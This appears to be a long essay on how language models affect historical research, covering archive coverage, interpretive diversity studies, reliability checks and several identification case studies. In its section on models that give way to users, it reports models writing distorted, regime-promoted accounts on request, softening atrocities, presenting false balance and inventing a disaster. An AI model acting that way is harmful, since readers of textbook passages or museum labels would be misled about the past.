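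Finally, the assistant may find the governor's reports, read them without error and repeat their categories. If the governor wrote of "disturbances" by "idle natives", an accurate summary may describe the rebellion as a problem of public order. The Havana prison registers have the same problem, since the clerks recorded the offence that the authorities alleged. Better transcription does not fix this, and adding more official reports could make it worse by giving the same view more weight. The historian has to ask who wrote each report and why, and an assistant could help by naming the author beside each claim.

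The most direct evidence of a model favouring a dominant view comes from Waddington, who asked four leading models in June 2025 to explain effective forest management. All four left out Indigenous practices, although mainstream environmental research has documented them extensively. A newer model did the same in March 2026. When Waddington pointed out the omission, each of the original four supplied the missing material, so they had been able to produce it but had left it out of their default answers.

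One model generated the explanation that it had "defaulted to a conventional Western forestry framework". Waddington rightly distrusts such explanations, because a model's output about itself is no more reliable than its output about anything else. One question about forestry is also limited evidence of how models handle history. But the pattern resembles Trouillot's example of the forgotten colonel, who was missing from the story even though he appeared in the documents. A user can recover this kind of material by asking for it, but must first know that it exists.

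### What cheaper tools open up

Many archives in less widely used languages or difficult scripts have never had the staff to transcribe more than a few volumes, and few outsiders could read the originals, so the alternative to an imperfect transcription is often none at all. Semnani and colleagues built the transcription model CHURRO partly for such cases. It cost about one-fifteenth as much to run as Gemini 2.5 Pro and did better on handwriting in 18 of 21 languages. Anyone can download it, so an archive can use it without sending its pages to a company abroad.

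Ottoman Turkish is a good example. Turkey replaced the Arabic script with the Latin alphabet in 1928, and most Turks today can't read what their great-grandparents wrote. Semnani and colleagues transcribed pages themselves to create what they describe as the first public dataset for Ottoman handwriting. CHURRO scored 69.1 on Turkish handwriting, compared with 45.7 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A transcription with roughly three in ten characters wrong is too inaccurate to quote, but it may be enough to tell a tax dispute from a marriage contract and show a specialist which page to read.

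Models can also make large collections manageable for people who already know the language. Jaskulski describes DeepPast, a project at the University of Hong Kong that uses them to trace ties between Confucian masters and disciples, and between patrons and clients, in 3.6 gigabytes of medieval Korean texts. The models prepare the data and the historians interpret it. The team runs smaller models on its own computers, so a project like this does not need the most expensive commercial system. Jaskulski also counts translation from less widely spoken languages among the reasons historians first welcomed the technology. Translation also makes it easier for a scholar who writes in Polish to get the attention of people who read only English.

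These benefits don't by themselves make coverage more even. Suppose cheaper digitisation doubled the scanned share of both invented collections, to 80% and 10%. The share that could reach an answer would rise to 60.8% for collection A and 3.5% for collection B. Twice as much of collection B would be available, but it would still supply about 5% of the evidence. That proportion changes only if someone spends more on collection B than on collection A. Commercial demand is unlikely to lead to this, because English records have more customers than Khmer ones.

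### Who decides what to open

The people described in archival records don't always want wider access to them. Suppose a visiting anthropologist in the 1920s wrote down a ceremony that, by custom, only certain members of a community may know about. The notebook now belongs to a university library, which may also own the copyright. The community may object to having the notebook photographed at all, or it may welcome a copy for its own members but object to publication. Permission for a researcher to read a document does not include permission for a company to train a model on it.

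Training makes such decisions hard to reverse. A library can take a scan off its website, but developers have no dependable way to remove what a model has learned from it except by retraining without the document. Retrieval leaves the archive with more control, because the document stays in a database and the system can check on each request whether the user may see it. For sensitive collections, this is a strong reason to prefer a retrieval-based assistant to a model trained on the records.

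Community control has drawbacks for historians. Leaders who speak for a community may have their own reasons to keep a document closed, and other members may disagree with them. Restrictions also create gaps that an assistant could easily misreport. If the assistant answers that it found no record of a ceremony, a researcher may conclude that none exists. The assistant would do better to report that the archive holds restricted material and whom to ask about access. Where even the existence of a record is sensitive, the archive can publish a general notice that some of its holdings don't appear in searches.

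## Loss of interpretive diversity

Two historians can read the same files, make no mistakes and still explain the events differently. Such disagreements expose weak arguments and send people back to the archives, and critics worry that they will become rarer if scholars all consult the same few language models. Studies outside history provide good evidence that models' answers vary less than people's. There is much less evidence on whether historians' work is becoming more alike.

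### What historians gain from disagreement

The French Revolution is a well-known example of interpretive diversity. In 1939 Georges Lefebvre explained 1789 as the moment when a bourgeoisie enriched by commerce took the political power that matched its wealth. Alfred Cobban objected in 1964 that the revolutionary deputies were mostly lawyers and office-holders, and that few were merchants or manufacturers. In 1978 François Furet shifted the argument from class to politics, stressing new ideas of popular sovereignty and the struggle over who could speak for the people. In 1996 Timothy Tackett concluded from the deputies' letters and diaries that many of them had become revolutionaries only through the events of 1789.

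All four accepted that the Estates-General met in May 1789 and that a crowd took the Bastille on 14 July. Their disagreement about which causes mattered most led to new research. Cobban's objection gave historians a reason to examine the deputies' occupations, and Tackett's question gave them a reason to read the deputies' letters. If everyone had settled on Lefebvre's account in 1939, historians would have had less reason to do either.

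*On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar, 2026) reviews the philosophical case for epistemic diversity. Helen Longino argued that a community whose members criticise one another can correct distortions that no individual could remove. Kevin Zollman argued that a community that agrees too quickly may settle on an inferior theory.

Interpretive disagreement differs from error and denial. A writer who dates the fall of the Bastille to 1790 has made an error that documents can correct. A Holocaust denier rejects a mass of independent evidence, including German records and survivors' testimony, to protect a conclusion. Cobban's argument about the French Revolution depended on evidence that could have proved it wrong, such as a count of deputies' occupations. The word "revisionist" blurs the difference because historians use it for Cobban and Furet, while deniers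 like to use it for themselves. Interpretive diversity includes only defensible accounts, so a model doesn't improve it by adding a false one.

### Three claims that need different evidence

People who warn that AI will make history uniform may mean that one model keeps giving similar answers, that different models agree with each other, or that historians who use models come to write alike. Researchers can test for repetition by asking one model the same question many times and comparing its answers with the range of defensible ones. They can test for agreement between models by asking several companies' models the same question and comparing their answers with those of different people.

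Convergence among historians is much harder to show. Researchers would have to compare historians' questions, sources and arguments before and after they adopted models, and do the same for similar historians who did not adopt them. Without that comparison group, convergence caused by a new scholarly fashion or a centenary could be mistaken for an effect of AI.

Any of these claims can be true without the others. Suppose one model always gives Lefebvre's explanation and another always gives Furet's. Historians who used one or the other would keep both accounts in circulation. Even if models can give varied answers, historians could converge by all accepting the first one they get. If historians used models only to transcribe letters, they might disagree as much as before, however repetitive the models were.

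### Measuring diversity

Ecologists have a measure for the variety of species in a forest that also works for interpretations:

D = exp(−Σ p ln p)

Here p is the share of answers that give a particular interpretation, and the sum covers all the interpretations. If a model gives each of four explanations of the Revolution a quarter of the time, D is 4. If it gives one of them 85% of the time and the others 5% each, the sum is about 0.59 and D is about 1.8. All four explanations still appear, but the answers are less varied than if the model had split them evenly between two explanations.

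D depends on which answers go into the calculation. A model that gives only Lefebvre's explanation has a D of 1, and so does a model that gives only Furet's. Pooling their answers in equal numbers gives a D of 2. If both models gave only Lefebvre's explanation, the pooled D would be 1.

D also depends on how the researcher sorts the answers. Splitting "economic causes" into "bread prices" and "taxes" raises D even though the model is unchanged. D also doesn't measure whether answers are true, so a conspiracy theory counts as much as Furet's interpretation.

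### How varied models' answers are

Wright, Masud and colleagues used D to measure the variety of factual claims in the output of 27 models released between late 2022 and August 2025 (*What and Whose Knowledge?*, 2025, revised 2026). They asked about each of 155 topics in 200 ways, for example by requesting an essay, and collected 1.7 million answers. Many of the topics were historical, such as the French Revolution, the Partition of India and South Africa's Rand Rebellion.

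The model Llama 3.1 70B then split the answers into 70 million separate claims. Another program put two claims in the same group if each implied the other. Comparing vectors, as archive assistants do, would not have been enough, because contradictory claims can have similar vectors. "Claude Shannon is the father of information theory" and the same sentence with "not" added have a similarity of 0.94.

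Rare claims often appear only in larger samples, so samples of equal size would understate how varied a model's claims are when it produces many rare ones. The researchers therefore trimmed the samples until each covered about the same share of the claims that the model tended to produce.

Variety increased over time in every model family except Qwen. GPT-5 had the highest average D, at 2,621. For comparison, up to 40 of the top Google results for each topic's name in January 2026 scored 3,110, about 19% more. The true gap is probably larger, because the search results covered less of what was available than the models' samples did.

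Models that answered from retrieved web pages scored about 657 points higher on diversity than models that answered from training alone, which averaged 940. Small models scored 219 points higher than medium-sized ones, and large models scored 186 points lower. Wright and colleagues suspect that large models memorise more and therefore repeat the same dominant claims. But small models also tend to make more mistakes, and each new mistake counts as another claim. The study did not measure accuracy, so it can't separate the two explanations.

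Without retrieval, D was similar for most countries' topics. Retrieval raised D most for topics from the United States, India, Russia, France and China, probably because the researchers had searched from the US. It also raised D more for countries with more varied search results (correlation 0.73). The team also compared the models' claims with Wikipedia articles for eight countries. For five of them, the models reflected the English edition significantly more than the local one, and no country showed the reverse. This fits the unequal coverage of languages described earlier.

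For historians, the main limitation is that a model could produce thousands of different claims about the French Revolution while always explaining it the same way. For example, "Bread was expensive in July 1789" and "the Estates-General met at Versailles" are different claims, but both are compatible with Lefebvre's interpretation and with Furet's.

Kirsten and colleagues tested more directly whether models repeat themselves. When asked 100 times to write about a famous physicist, models named only about 6% of the physicists on Wikipedia's list, and most often chose Einstein. When asked ten times to prove that there are infinitely many primes, they gave Euclid's proof every time, although there are at least 200 known proofs. All these answers were correct. Different models favoured different people, so the study is stronger evidence that individual models repeat themselves than that models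 agree with each other.

### When five models enter the same debate

The best evidence of agreement between models comes from public debate. *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) used 195 debates from the *New York Times* and 61 from the *Boston Review*, in which several invited writers had answered the same question. Models from five developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and MiniMax) answered the same questions, producing 23,381 essays. Gemini 3 Flash then identified each essay's main argument and supporting arguments, and judged which ones substantially overlapped.

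The researchers wanted to know how many arguments were unique within a debate. Larger groups offer more chances of a match, so they calculated how likely each argument would be to look unique in a sample of fixed size:

chance = C(n − 1 − d, m − 1) / C(n − 1, m − 1)

Here n is the number of arguments in the group, d is how many of the others match this one, and m is the sample size. C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. One debate was about whether Americans were too obsessed with cleanliness. Two of the nine human writers wanted to keep basic hygiene but stop pursuing total sterility. For each of their arguments, n is 9 and d is 1, so the chance that none of the other four arguments in a sample of five matches it is C(7, 4) / C(8, 4) = 35/70, or 50%. All five models made this argument, so the chance for each of them was zero. Other human writers discussed religious purification,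 or how ideas of hygiene differ between cultures.

This table shows the average share of unique arguments. The rows for supporting arguments compare essays that made the same main argument.

| Arguments | Human writers | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Main, *New York Times* | 65.3% | 3.4% |
| Main, *Boston Review* | 78.6% | 18.4% |
| Supporting, *New York Times* | 41.0% | 9.1% |
| Supporting, *Boston Review* | 42.2% | 16.3% |

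The design probably exaggerates the gap in main arguments. The researchers used one representative argument for each model, which removes its less typical answers. Editors also tend to commission debates from people who will disagree, so the human writers were probably more varied than a random group of experts. Still, these choices don't easily explain a difference as large as 65.3% versus 3.4%. Memorisation of old debates doesn't explain it either, since the gap persisted in the six most recent *Boston Review* forums (84.0% for people and 35.6% for models).

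The models' supporting arguments were also more general than the human writers'. A human writer might cite the failure to prepare for Hurricane Sandy, while a model would more often write that "research indicates" something, or recommend a policy without naming a case.

Part of the explanation may be that programs used to rate models' answers give common arguments higher ratings. Kim and colleagues tested six such programs, including some trained on human preferences. In most debates, all six gave higher ratings to essays whose main argument other writers shared, although for one program the difference was not statistically significant on the human essays. If developers use similar ratings in training, they may be teaching models to avoid unusual arguments.

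### Which ideas disappear

An overall measure of diversity can't show which ideas a model has stopped mentioning. In *Narrowing the Horizon*, Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) tracked individual ideas through post-training, the further training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. They compared each raw model with its post-trained versions across eight families of downloadable models. They used 64 wordings of a question asking for the best or most promising response to climate change, posed each wording 50 times, and sorted the replies into 48 topics.

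Post-training made renewable energy much more common in models' answers, and social and political approaches and alternative economic systems less common. The researchers report that renewable energy was about 45 times more likely to appear in large post-trained models than in small raw ones, but this figure is an odds ratio. If a raw model mentioned renewable energy in 10% of its answers, its odds would be 1 to 9. Multiplying them by 44.7 gives odds of about 5 to 1, or 83% of answers, about eight times as many.

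A second test, on poverty and homelessness, had similar results. Post-training and larger size together multiplied a model's odds of mentioning universal basic income by about 27 and divided its odds of mentioning landlord reform by about 22.

The prompts often asked for a single best solution in one sentence, which leaves little room for variety, but the raw models faced the same limit. The direction of the change also varied. Post-training made the downloadable models mention nuclear power less, but the four newer commercial models, all cheap, fast versions current in early 2026, mentioned it much more often. Asking those models to brainstorm first made their answers more varied overall but displaced clean transport. A historian who checked only the overall variety of a model's answers could therefore miss that a whole school of thought had disappeared.

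### How far this applies to history

Kim and colleagues warn that their findings may not transfer to research writing. The debates they used were mostly about what people should do now, and a writer could answer them from general knowledge. Historians explain what happened, and the surviving documents limit what they can argue.

How much the findings apply probably depends on what the historian gives the model. A historian who only asks what caused the French Revolution is asking much the same kind of question as the cleanliness debate, so several models may well give the same balanced list of causes. The debate studies are weak evidence about what happens when a historian supplies 300 newly transcribed letters, because those contain details the model has not seen before. The model might still group the letters under familiar headings.

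Werner (2026) describes a small pilot study in *AI's Personas and Historical Knowledge*. In February 2026, Werner put five history questions from a Polish school textbook to ChatGPT with default settings, ChatGPT prompted to act as an analytical researcher, and two systems that had a copy of the textbook. One question was whether Alexander of Macedon deserves to be called "the Great". The answer depends on whether greatness means conquest, lasting influence or moral conduct.

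The two systems that used the textbook tended to sound like a textbook. The researcher prompt led ChatGPT to write more about the criteria for a judgement. Five questions are too few to establish a general pattern, but the result helps explain when retrieval adds variety. The models in Wright and colleagues' study drew on up to 20 web pages by different authors, while Werner's systems had a single book. An archive assistant that searches only one government's files is much like Werner's systems.

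### Models that give way to the user

A model can also be too willing to supply a different account. Ortu, Yook and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Rewrite History?*, used the same 500 contested events as *Preserving Historical Truth*. For each event they wrote a factual account and a distorted one that a government or political movement had promoted. They asked five models about each event in 11 formats, including textbook passages, museum labels and social media posts, then asked again, explicitly requesting the distorted version. Three other models judged whether each answer was closer to the factual account. The table shows how often the majority judged that an answer was not closer to the factual account.

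| Model | Neutral request | Request for the distorted version |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-3-mini | 10.6% | 83.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.9% | 94.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 21.4% | 96.3% |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 31.6% | 96.9% |

With neutral requests, the models seldom endorsed the distorted version outright. Such endorsements made up 0.8% to 4.2% of the ratings of their non-factual answers. The models more often left out or softened the worst facts, for example by describing a genocide as "population displacement". They also commonly presented the factual and distorted accounts as equally valid. This false balance made up 44.7% of the ratings for Grok-3-mini.

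"Systemic failure", as Ortu and colleagues describe the right-hand column, is too strong a term for some of the formats. If someone asks for one side of a debate, a model that writes it has followed a reasonable instruction, and a historian of propaganda might need such a text. The danger is greater with a museum label or a textbook passage, because readers will not know what the user asked for.

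The category of non-factual answers also mixes denial with plain error. Asked for a museum label about a serious Soviet industrial accident in 1957, one model described a burst dam that had killed hundreds of people. The intended event was the Kyshtym disaster, in which a tank of nuclear waste exploded and contaminated part of the Urals. Soviet officials had concealed the explosion, but the model made up the dam. No professional historians helped write the accounts, and all five models date from 2025 or earlier.

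The results still show a problem with judging models by variety alone. A request for "the other side" might produce Cobban's reply to Lefebvre or a regime's denial of a massacre, and D would rise in both cases. A historian therefore needs the model to attribute each account and give the evidence for it.

### Are historians becoming more alike?

None of these studies measured historians' topics or arguments before and after they began to use models, so convergence among historians is still a hypothesis. Research on other kinds of writing makes it plausible. Kim and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser, who gave some short-story writers access to ideas from a model. Those writers' stories were individually more creative but more similar to one another. Sourati (2026) argues that models encourage uniform styles and concepts because they reproduce dominant patterns.

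Unlike fiction writers, though, historians start with sources and with colleagues who will challenge them. Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, study how AI-written accounts of the past affect people's views, but this doesn't show whether scholars' accounts are converging.

Any effect on published history may also be hard to see at first. If historians in a field are evenly split between four interpretations, D is 4. Suppose half of them start to rely on a model and come to share its preferences, with 85% choosing one interpretation and 5% choosing each of the others. Across the whole field, 55% would then hold the favoured interpretation and 15% would hold each of the others, so D would fall to about 3.3. This is an extreme case, because few historians would give up their views so easily, but all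 four interpretations would survive and a reader might not notice any change.

Many books published in 2026 began as research projects before their authors used language models. In Active History's *How Do We Talk about LLMs?* (2026), a historian who uses the newest systems argues that the vast majority of the profession has not seen how they work, because they take effort to learn and need expensive subscriptions. A study of current publications could therefore find no change in interpretive diversity and still be a poor guide to what will happen when most historians use these systems.

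Researchers could run a better test, without waiting for books to be published, by giving a few dozen historians the same box of unfamiliar documents and randomly assigning half of the historians to work with a model. Each would write a research proposal, and other historians, without being told who had used a model, could compare the questions and arguments in the two sets. Researchers could also vary when participants consult the model, since someone who has already formed a view may be less likely to adopt one the model suggests.

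### Several models and better prompts

One proposed remedy is to use more kinds of model. In *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, Hodel and West (2025) studied the effects of training models on model-generated text. They divided a fixed collection of Wikipedia text among one, two, four or 16 copies of a small model and trained each copy on its share. The copies then generated text, which the researchers pooled, shuffled and divided again for the next round of training. After each of ten rounds, they tested how well the models predicted genuine Wikipedia text.

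A single model did best at first because it had all the data, but it got worse in later rounds. Averaged over all ten rounds, a group of four models did best. With larger models, the best group size rose to 16. Replacing a tenth of the generated text with real text in each round reduced the damage but barely changed the best group size.

The experiment supports the idea that models can correct one another if they have learned different things. But its models were tiny by current standards, with 125 to 350 million parameters, and predicting Wikipedia text is very different from preserving rival interpretations. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that commercial models from different companies may not differ enough to correct one another, so a historian who gets the same answer from five chatbots cannot assume that these are five independent opinions.

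Historians can also ask models for more varied answers. In Kirsten and colleagues' test, every model named more people when the user asked for alternatives, and repeated follow-up requests worked better than asking for several answers at once. However, in 22% of rounds the model failed to add a valid new name, and Qwen 2.5 often produced people who did not fit the request.

When Kim and colleagues asked five language models for essays that were as diverse as possible, the share of unique main arguments rose to between 45% (GPT) and 82% (Gemini). A typical model's essays still contained only about half of the human writers' arguments, and the five models' essays combined contained 73.9%. The combined essays included 98.1% of the arguments that several people had made, but only 67.8% of those made by one person.

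Rare arguments matter a great deal to historians because a new interpretation usually starts with one person. A model asked for rival explanations of the French Revolution will probably include Cobban's, since historians have discussed it for sixty years. It is less likely to include one from a doctoral thesis that nobody has cited yet. Historians can name the schools they want it to compare, but only if they already know about them.

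### The optimists' reply

The historian Nils Gilman expects models to make historical work more original. In the essay *AI Is the Historiographical Wave of the Future*, Gilman recalls starting a dissertation in 1995 on modernisation theory, a set of post-war American ideas about how poor countries develop. Gilman planned to spend a year or more in the library, going through fifty years of journals page by page. Then JSTOR, a digital library of scholarly journals, made some of them searchable.

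Within days, a search for "modernization" showed that the word was much more common in sociology and political science journals than in economics journals, although the theory's best-known advocate, Walt Rostow, was an economist. Gilman dropped most of the economics and read about American liberalism instead, which led to the central argument of the resulting book. Gilman admits that this meant missing context and chance discoveries, but thinks the gain was far greater.

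Gilman expects language models to have a similar effect on a larger scale. They could trace how ideas spread through thousands of letters, leaving historians more time to read other scholars and visit archives. Most documents will probably never be digitised, so finding important ones on paper would become a more valuable skill. Models can also make new subjects possible, as they did for the Havana prison project. Cheap translation lets one historian attempt cross-country comparisons that once required a team.

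This is a good argument about what one historian can gain, but it doesn't address variety across the profession. If a hundred graduate students search the same journals for the same word, each may save a year, but they may all arrive at the same starting point. Similarly, the story writers in Doshi and Hauser's study produced better individual work but less variety overall. Whether the same happens in history depends partly on how historians use the time they save. Spending a year in an undigitised provincial archive would probably add to the range of interpretations, but using it to write three more articles from the same database might not.

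It also matters which tasks historians hand over. Gilman used JSTOR to find where a word appeared, then supplied the explanation. But Gilman also suggests having a model draft a 1,500-word account of how Black American intellectuals' views of Marcus Garvey changed in the 1920s, as a provocation for the historian to rewrite. Such a draft already contains a choice of turning points and an account of who disagreed with whom. A historian can reject all of that, but may find it hard to read the letters afterwards without looking for the draft's story in them. Reading a good part of the letters first would reduce this risk, but would use up some of the time saved.

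Gilman thinks the collapse of research funding and the dismantling of research universities threaten history far more than language models do. Those losses also reduce interpretive diversity, because fewer historians produce fewer competing interpretations. If universities employ fewer historians because language models speed up research, the two threats will be hard to separate.

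## What reliable assistance would require

A historian deciding whether to hand a task to a language model needs to know how often the model gets that task right, and whether anyone would notice when it didn't. A tool gives reliable assistance if it is usually right for the task at hand and its user can tell when it is not. Benchmarks mostly measure the first condition, but the second can matter more:

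errors left = e × (1 − d)

The number of errors left in a database depends on both the share of entries the tool gets wrong and the share of those errors that the user catches. Suppose one program misreads 2% of the entries in a register but marks nine in ten of its mistakes as doubtful, so that someone checks and corrects them. That leaves 20 wrong entries in 10,000. A second program misreads only 0.5% but marks none of its mistakes, which leaves 50. The less accurate program produces the better database, though someone has to check the entries it marks.

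How many errors get caught also depends on the user. Waddington, who got conflicting answers from ChatGPT about one children's book, concludes that "the failures are visible only to the people who least need the tool". The American Historical Association similarly advises that people need expertise before they rely on AI. This view is a little too pessimistic, because a person who doesn't know the answer can still catch a mistake if the tool leads them to the right page.

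### Instrument, assistant or witness

People trust a thermometer because someone has compared it with a standard and its error stays about the same from day to day. They trust a research assistant because they have seen the assistant's earlier work, can ask how it was done, and know the assistant has a reputation to lose. Historians ask whether a witness was there, what the witness stood to gain, and whether anyone independent confirms the story.

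A model is most like an instrument when it does a task such as transcribing a prison register. It repeats the same task thousands of times, so a historian can measure its errors. But those measurements don't carry over to other collections or to the model that replaces it.

An AI agent trying to identify who drew an anonymous sketchbook is more like a human assistant than a tool, since nobody can calibrate a tool on a question that comes up only once. But this comparison is too generous, because a human assistant can usually explain how they reached a conclusion, while a model's account of its own work is unreliable.

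A witness is the worst comparison for a language model, because the model was not present at any of the events it describes. Some rules for questioning witnesses still help. A leading question tends to produce the answer it suggests. Two witnesses who read the same newspaper do not confirm each other, and models trained on much the same text can likewise share a mistake.

Historians can measure a model's accuracy when they use it for repetitive work. Its answer to a one-off question is a lead, and the value of that answer depends on the documents it leads to.

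### What to ask of a tool

Each claim should link to an image of the source page, precisely enough for a reader to find the line. A program can test whether the links open, but a person has to read a random sample of the pages and record whether they support the claims. Some commercial products have moved in this direction. According to *GPT-6 Astra, Quoted Sources, and Complete Run Transcripts* (2026), a list of updates from the software company V7 Labs, source references in its product now show the exact text behind an answer. Historians also need the image, because if a model has misread "García" as "Garza", the quoted transcription will match the answer and only the image will reveal the mistake.

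It is harder to get a model to abstain when the sources don't support an answer. Telling a model to mark unreadable text does not guarantee that it will, as the tests on damaged microfilm showed. A historian could test abstention by mixing 50 questions that a collection can answer with 50 that it can't, then counting invented answers and needless refusals. Counting only the invented answers would favour a tool that refused everything.

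Newer models may also indicate uncertainty in ways that are hard to interpret. Humphries (2026), in *GPT 6.2 Astra Solves a Historical Mystery*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra gives riddle-like answers that seem wrong at first but turn out to be technically correct. This seems to Humphries to happen when the evidence is incomplete or the task is impossible. If so, the answers do indicate uncertainty, but a user who hasn't worked with the model for weeks could easily miss it.

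Historians also need error rates for the collection they are using, broken down by the features that matter to them, such as names, dates, marginal notes and each clerk's handwriting. No vendor can supply these in advance, so someone has to transcribe a sample by hand, compare it with the model's version, and repeat the check when the model changes. The University of Washington Department of History asks scholars to publish the results with their data, including how they made the transcription, how much of it they checked, the error rate, and which features of the original the transcription leaves out.

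A statement of what the tool did not search matters most when it finds nothing, because relevant records may exist that it could not search. *History Lab AI* (2025), a presentation by Columbia University's History Lab about an experimental chatbot for historical archives, reports such gaps. *Foreign Relations of the United States*, the official series of American diplomatic documents, contains fewer documents in its later volumes. Releases fall sharply after the 1960s, and the government still withholds all cables with the highest classification.

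An assistant that finds no discussion of a coup in the cables of 1975 should add that the top secret cables are missing. An archivist could test for this by asking questions about known gaps in the records and counting how many replies mention the gap. A help page describes the limits of the Luxembourg newspaper assistant, but someone reading a single answer may never open it.

A historian can easily test repeatability by asking the same question ten times, in the same words and in different ones, and comparing the conclusions and the documents cited. Waddington's three sessions would have failed this test. Passing does not show that the answers are correct, since a model can give the same wrong date ten times. Repeating a run also becomes impossible once the company withdraws the model, so a project should keep the output, the version, the date and the full log. V7 Labs' product now stores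 every message a user sends during a run instead of a summary.

Finally, the tool should show rival interpretations where historians disagree. To test this, a few specialists would first list the defensible accounts of an event and the evidence for each, then check whether the tool's answer includes those accounts, attributes them correctly and leaves out refuted ones. Current models can do much of this on request, but a user who doesn't know about the dispute has no reason to ask.

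### Checking by sample

Nobody can check every entry in a large database, so projects check a sample. Suppose a historian picks 300 entries at random from a transcribed register, compares each with the page and finds no errors. The true error rate could still be above zero. If it is p, the chance that all 300 entries are correct is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The historian looks for the value of p at which such a clean sample would turn up only 5% of the time:

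(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.00994

If a check of 300 entries finds no errors, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 1%. A single error among the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%. When a sample has no errors, the bound is approximately 3/n, where n is the number of entries checked, so lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000 error-free entries.

The calculation assumes that the historian drew the entries from the whole register. Three hundred entries from ten neighbouring pages might all be in one clerk's tidy handwriting. The calculation also assumes that the checker catches every error in the sample. If the checker misses one error in five, perhaps because they have already seen the model's reading and find it convincing, the bound rises to about 1.2%.

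In a register of 20,000 entries, an error rate of 1% means 200 wrong entries. For a study of the average age of prisoners, 200 small and random errors would hardly matter. But suppose that only ten entries are wrong and that these ten turn free people into enslaved ones. A sample of 300 has about an 86% chance of containing none of them:

(1 − 300/20,000)¹⁰ ≈ 0.86

An argument about the illegal enslavement of free people might rest on those ten entries. A random sample can't be relied on to catch errors in them, so the historian also has to check every entry the argument depends on.

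Even that does not catch omissions, which Sanjurjo considers the Havana model's typical error. If the model skipped a prisoner, the database has no row for that person, so the sample has to come from the page images instead of the database. A checker could number the lines on every photographed page, pick 300 at random, transcribe everything on each line and in the margin beside it, and only then look at the model's version.

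Rare kinds of text need their own sample. Suppose 2% of the entries carry a marginal note recording a death. A random 300 will include about six such notes. If the model caught all six, the upper bound on the share of death notes it misses is:

1 − 0.05^(1/6) ≈ 0.39

So the model might be missing more than a third of the deaths even though the sample looked perfect. To count deaths, someone would have to go through many pages looking only for those notes.

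### Problems with checkable answers

Checking is much easier when a right answer is easy to recognise. Breen used this principle to choose problems for trials of GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. Experts should already have identified the problem, and all the necessary data should be digitised and accessible. The problem should also suit the models' particular strengths, such as working in several languages, doing advanced mathematics, writing custom code, or searching large amounts of material without supervision. Most importantly, it must be possible to prove or disprove the solution. Breen suspects that the lack of such proof in the humanities explains why models have advanced so much faster in mathematics.

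Three kinds of problem fit these criteria: breaking codes, tracing a text through translations and adaptations, and connecting findings that specialists in different fields have published separately. Codes are the clearest case because a wrong key to a long message almost always produces nonsense, so a readable text is strong evidence that the key is right. *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Carter Church, using GPT-6 Astra, took six hours to solve a coded message written on Napoleon's orders in 1809.

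Breen's own trials vary in how well they meet the criteria. GPT-6 Astra identified the French alchemical text from which Isaac Newton had freely translated a passage into Latin. Anyone who reads both languages can check the match by comparing the two passages. Breen says only that nobody seems to have made the match before, which is harder to establish.

Another trial concerned *Liber Loagaeth*, a book that the Elizabethan occultist John Dee believed angels had dictated in code through his associate Edward Kelley. The model concluded that the book consists almost entirely of nonsense syllables. It also compared the repetition of characters with Dee's diary and inferred that Kelley grew lazier after a certain date. Breen finds the verdict sensible, since Kelley was fairly clearly a charlatan, but it does not meet Breen's most important criterion. Failing to find a code doesn't prove there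 isn't one, and the repetition could have other causes.

A model may also give a correct answer without leaving a usable record of how it got there. GPT-6 Astra broke a German Enigma message of 10 July 1941 that had resisted earlier attempts. Frode Weierud, a historian of cryptology quoted by Breen, was still working through the model's logs. The model had apparently found an announcement on Weierud's website about related radio messages in the German federal archives. It cited two archival files by their correct references, but the files were not on the website, and Weierud could not tell where the model had found them. It also mentioned a private collection that he could not identify.

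A complete log of a model's work is not enough if experts can't reconstruct from it which documents the model used. This hardly matters to a codebreaker, because the decrypted message is enough to show that the decryption worked, but a historian who wanted to cite the documents would have no provenance for them.

### The anonymous sketchbook

Most historical questions have no equivalent of a readable message. Humphries's test of GPT-6.2 Astra was closer to ordinary archival research. In 2020, Yale's Beinecke Library bought an anonymous sketchbook of an 1808 journey from Montreal to Fort William, on Lake Superior, and back. It has 84 pages, 34 of them with drawings, and only three of the drawings are dated. Humphries had spent many hours over several years trying to identify the artist.

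GPT-6.2 Astra took 22 minutes to propose Louis-Guy-Charles-Guillaume de Rohan-Chabot, Viscount of Chabot, as the author of an 1808 album. Chabot was a French aristocrat who had served in the British Army. Radar Digital's *GPT-6.2 Astra identifies author of 1808 album in 22 minutes* (2026) retraces the evidence. The diary of Joseph Frobisher, a Montreal fur trader, records Chabot leaving for the interior on 6 June 1808. The artist's drawing of Chaudière Falls, in present-day Ottawa, is dated 8 June. Thousands of travellers used that route in the early nineteenth century, so the match made Chabot a good candidate but did not prove that he was the artist.

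The model then found a footnote in a 2014 doctoral thesis by the historian Juliette Reboul that mentioned a diary of Chabot's journey. The diary was on microfilm, with copies at Cleveland State University. The model had not read it but predicted that it would settle the question, and Humphries ordered a copy. The diary's handwriting resembled the captions in the sketchbook, and the dates and places matched. On 18 June, the day he reached Fort St. Joseph on Lake Huron, Chabot wrote "I made a sketch" and described the view of the fort that appears in the sketchbook.

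This is strong evidence, and none of it depends on trusting the model. A resemblance between two hands might have misled someone who had wanted an answer for years, but the diary entry would be hard to explain if another person had drawn the fort. Humphries also gave the problem to Claude Fable 5.2, which proposed Chabot after about 35 minutes but did not find the diary. Agreement between two models on a name would have been much weaker evidence than the diary entry.

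Further confirmation came after publication. Humphries (2026), in *The Implications of Fast History*, reports that Abe Zettek, the curator of Fort William Historical Park, got in touch to say that he and a colleague, Shawn Patterson, had identified Chabot two years earlier. Zettek had later found the diary too. They had been preparing an in-person exhibition and had put nothing online, so the model can't have copied their answer. Anyone who relied on an online search, with or without AI, would also have wrongly reported that the artist was still unknown.

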